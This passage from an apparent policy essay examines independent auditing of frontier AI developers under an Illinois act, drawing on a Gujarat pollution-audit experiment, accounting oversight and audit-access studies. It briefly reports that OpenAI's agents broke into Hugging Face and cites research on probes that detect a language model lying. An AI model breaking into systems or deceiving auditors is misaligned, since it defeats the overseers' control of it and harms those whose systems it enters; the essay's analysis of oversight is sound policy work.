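4. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must also cover the auditor's methods, evidence and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.
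5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.
6. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a developer that hires one in early 2028 might publish nothing until 2029. The Act also does not expressly forbid the auditor from selling the developer other services, as Andersen did to Enron. The ban on fees that depend on the audit's result is useful, but a developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

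The audit checks whether a developer followed its own procedures, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 20 questions about making biological weapons. The auditor can confirm that staff asked all 20 and recorded the answers, but doesn't have to consider whether 20 questions are enough. A developer that advertised a clean audit as proof of safety might therefore breach the ban on misleading statements.

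Auditors have the most room to go further when they assess internal controls. They must check whether the company has appointed senior staff to carry out the rules and given them real power. An auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety has no authority to delay a release.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Gujarat, the Indian state that took part in the inspection experiment, introduced audits of heavily polluting factories in 1996 because its High Court thought government inspections were failing. An auditor visits each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. When Duflo and her colleagues began their study, factories chose and paid their auditors. Some safeguards were stricter than those in Illinois. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could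 audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors caught filing inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

The system still worked badly. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although taking and analyzing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. This suggests auditors often skipped measurements and made up the results.

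Duflo and colleagues tested a different system in 2009 and 2010, working with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories subject to this kind of audit in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 factories for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four features:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
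- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

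Near the end, the researchers also ran backchecks at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. A reading in that range makes a factory look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

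Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on the factories that the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

Factories in the new group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the old group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely imposed harsh penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where the excess was small. The size of the average effect is less certain than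 the change in reporting, because a few factories in the old group had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to about 0.11 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced the four features as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but a comparison over time is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits.

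Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system in 2015 and now requires auditors to be randomly assigned, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

### What Illinois could borrow from Gujarat

| | Gujarat's old system | The experiment | Illinois |
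|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed, then linked to accuracy | Negotiated, but can't depend on the results |
| Second check | Very little | 20% of readings | None required |
| Longest run with one client | Three years | Two-year trial | No limit |
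| Who receives the full report | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | The developer |

Illinois adopted only one of the features, a fee that doesn't depend on the results, and in a weak form. On limiting repeat contracts and giving access to the full report, its law is weaker than the system that failed in Gujarat.

Pollution is easier to audit than AI safety. Two technicians who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. Some facts about an AI company are just as easy to check twice, such as whether staff completed a promised test or how many people could copy the model weights. A second auditor can read the same logs and catch a false answer. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a safeguard was "appropriate", and a bonus for matching the second auditor's view would reward agreement rather than accuracy. The Gujarat result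 therefore applies better to the procedural audit that Illinois requires than to an audit of whether a model is safe.

Illinois would have few developers to audit. If there were six, backchecking 20% of the audits would mean about one a year, and the other five auditors would have little to fear. It would be better to have a second team recheck a fifth of the items in every audit. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, so reassigning them at random every year would waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields. Illinois could assign an auditor for three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it without the state's consent. Large developers already pay the state's costs of administering the Act, so legislators could collect a fixed audit fee in the same way.

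Better auditing might not improve companies' behavior much. In Gujarat, pollution fell where the regulator was likely to impose severe sanctions, but the Illinois penalties are probably too small to deter a developer from skipping expensive tests.

### What an auditor needs to see

Developers worry that outside auditors will leak trade secrets or users' data, so auditors and companies often argue over access to models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied whether an auditor with less access can compensate with other resources. They varied how far the auditor could see inside a model, how many queries it could make, and how much computing it could use. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out the audit, and measured computing by the probe's size.

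| Task for the auditor | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing |
| Detect whether the developer swapped the model's real answer for its answer to another input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Detect whether a language model is lying | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer; more queries and computing helped modestly |

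For some audits, then, a company could refuse to show the inside of its model and offer more queries and computing instead. These would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspected the company of faking the model's answers. Seeing more of the model didn't always help the probe with kinds of lies it had not been trained on, but more computing did. The classifiers were far simpler than a frontier model, so these results are better evidence of which resources matter for a task than of how much of them an auditor of a frontier developer would need.

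An Illinois auditor will depend more on records than on any of these. It will need dated test logs, internal messages about release decisions, and private interviews with the staff who ran the tests. It is less clear whether "all materials reasonably necessary" includes the model itself. A developer could argue that a procedural audit doesn't require querying the model. But an auditor who doubts a published test score would want to repeat the test on the same version of the model. Lawmakers could prevent this dispute by listing logs, interviews, model queries and computing time in the statute.

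Without such rules, the company sets the terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had agreed in advance on seven questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report. This was better than no investigation, but researchers limited to a fixed list of questions can't follow up on unexpected answers.

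The EU's Code of Practice is more specific, though it covers outside evaluators of models, not compliance auditors. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, notes that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get enough computing power, information about training and earlier results, and a version of the model with few safety restrictions, provided the model stays secure.

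An annual audit can miss a lot, since a developer may release several models between audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes continuous assurance that responds to changes in risk, and graded "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit should provide. Illinois could move toward continuous assurance by having the auditor check the records for each major release within a month of that release, while staff still remember what happened, and combine the results in the annual report.

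### How many qualified auditors are there?

Nobody appears to have published a count of people qualified to audit frontier developers. The number needed depends on the type of audit. If six developers each required eight people for three months a year, compliance audits would need the equivalent of 12 full-time staff. Testing the models would take many more. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimate that some tests would need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat, and that a public body doing this work for the whole US industry might need hundreds of staff.

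Finding qualified people for compliance audits therefore looks manageable. A large accounting firm could meet the Illinois competence test by contracting with a few safety specialists. But many of the people who know how frontier developers run their tests have worked for one, and some may still own shares in it. The Act bans financial interests between the developer and the "third party" it hires, but for individuals on the audit team it requires only that the report disclose any conflicts. Legislators should bar people from the team if they own a stake in the developer or worked there in the past two years.

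A small market makes the conflict of interest worse. An auditor with only two frontier clients loses half its income from this work if one leaves. But a small market also gives auditors a reason to be careful, because everyone in the industry would hear about one who missed a serious breach. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can improve audits in concentrated markets, but think recent American history shows it isn't enough without a regulator.

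Six companies promised the White House task force that they would hire external safety auditors by the end of December 2026. Their choices will give some evidence about the supply of auditors. If several of them choose the same firm, or one that already sells them other services, Illinois will have a year to tighten its independence rules before the first audits.

### Who audits the auditors?

In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Its inspectors also review a sample of finished audits. In 2023, they found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Investors could not have discovered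 these failures by reading the auditors' reports.

Congress left the basic conflict of interest in place, since companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this requirement.

Illinois has no similar body. The Act penalizes only developers, so an auditor who signs a false report faces no penalty under it, although fraud law might apply. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". General standards cover gathering evidence and staying independent, but none specifies how many safety tests an auditor should sample or when a deviation from a framework is material. Until someone writes such standards, auditors will decide these questions with clients who prefer lenient answers.

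In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim, Martin and colleagues propose a permanent board to write and update audit standards. They argue that fixed standards are "actively harmful" because inconsistent ones multiply and soon go out of date. Within about a year, for example, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to handle images. They also want auditors to examine how a company builds its models and whether its employees take safety seriously, as aviation auditors do.

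Their argument is strong for tests of dangerous capabilities, which developers have to keep redesigning as models improve, but weaker for compliance audits. A rule that auditors must check a random sample of test logs against the original computer records would still make sense in ten years. Illinois could therefore publish basic rules on sampling, evidence and materiality now and leave the technical standards for a board to set later.

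There are only a few audits a year, so the state doesn't need an oversight board as large as accounting's. A handful of specialists in the emergency management agency could approve auditors, review their working papers on site and ban those who had missed obvious breaches. The Act would have to give the agency these powers. A ban should also apply in any other state that adopts the audit requirement, so that it is useful to developers in several states.

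### Government auditors or private ones

Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk fields, mostly in the US, including aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could be catastrophic, risks were hard to measure, information was sensitive and there were few companies, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. Private auditors did more where there were many companies or products and checks were routine, as with radio devices and company accounts.

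They therefore recommend that governments take part in the most dangerous tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms could audit companies' governance and security and run simple benchmark tests while a public body supervises them. By this reasoning, Illinois was right to give a procedural audit to private firms but should also have required public supervision of them.

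The comparison shows what governments do, but the researchers did not measure whether any of the nine systems prevented harm. Some of their measures were also crude. For example, they estimated how much the public cared about a risk by counting Google News results. The case for government testing of dangerous capabilities rests more on the practical reasons they give, which are that government staff can hold security clearances and don't need the developer to hire them again.

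Government auditors can fail too. Gujarat introduced private audits because public inspection didn't seem to work. New York City's officials had no financial stake in the employers they reviewed, but they missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found. The city officials lacked expertise, and a state agency that can't match AI companies' salaries could easily have the same problem.

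The Gujarat experiment combined the two approaches by using private auditors for a public purpose, chosen by an outsider and paid from a public-style fund. This seems the best model for compliance audits, because the state gets specialists without employing them all year and the developer can't replace a strict auditor. However, auditors may try to please the officials who select them, and officials may favor firms with political connections. Random selection from an approved list would reduce both risks. For tests that could reveal how to build a weapon, a federal team with clearances would be safer than a private firm chosen by a state.

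### What a prosecutor can do with an audit report

An honest audit report could save the attorney general months of work, because the auditor must describe and explain each material deviation. If the auditor reported that a developer had skipped its biological-weapons tests for two models, the attorney general would know which promise to investigate, which records to demand and whom to question. The lead auditor signs the report, so the attorney general would also know who could explain the findings in court.

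The attorney general may receive much less than that. Developers can redact the report on the same grounds as their other published documents, and the state gets only a redacted copy, even on request. A company could hide which test it skipped, on which model and why, leaving only a statement that it had deviated from an unspecified procedure. The Act has no procedure for an independent person to check the redactions.

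The attorney general could seek the full report through a subpoena or a lawsuit. The company would argue that legislators had deliberately limited the state to a redacted copy. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from public records law, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some of them. Excessive redaction could itself violate the Act, because the Act penalizes a developer that fails to publish or transmit a "compliant" document. It would be simpler to amend the Act to let the attorney general's technical staff read the full report in a secure room and to require the auditor to certify that each redaction was necessary.

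A clean audit report can protect a developer, even though the Act doesn't make it a defense. A developer accused of misleading the public about its compliance could cite the report as evidence that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. A judge might also treat a breach as less severe if an independent expert had missed it. This protection is fair if the developer gave the auditor everything the auditor asked for. If the developer withheld the relevant logs, the attorney general could argue that it never had the audit the law requires and seek a penalty for that. Auditors should therefore list in the report every record they requested but did not receive.

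If audit reports can be used as evidence, staff may say less in interviews because they expect a prosecutor to read the findings, and developers will have more reason to look for a lenient auditor. The attorney general could limit both effects by publishing a policy of seeking lower penalties for breaches that a developer discloses fully and fixes quickly. That policy should not cover repeated breaches, or a developer could skip the same test every year, report it, and pay a lower penalty each time.
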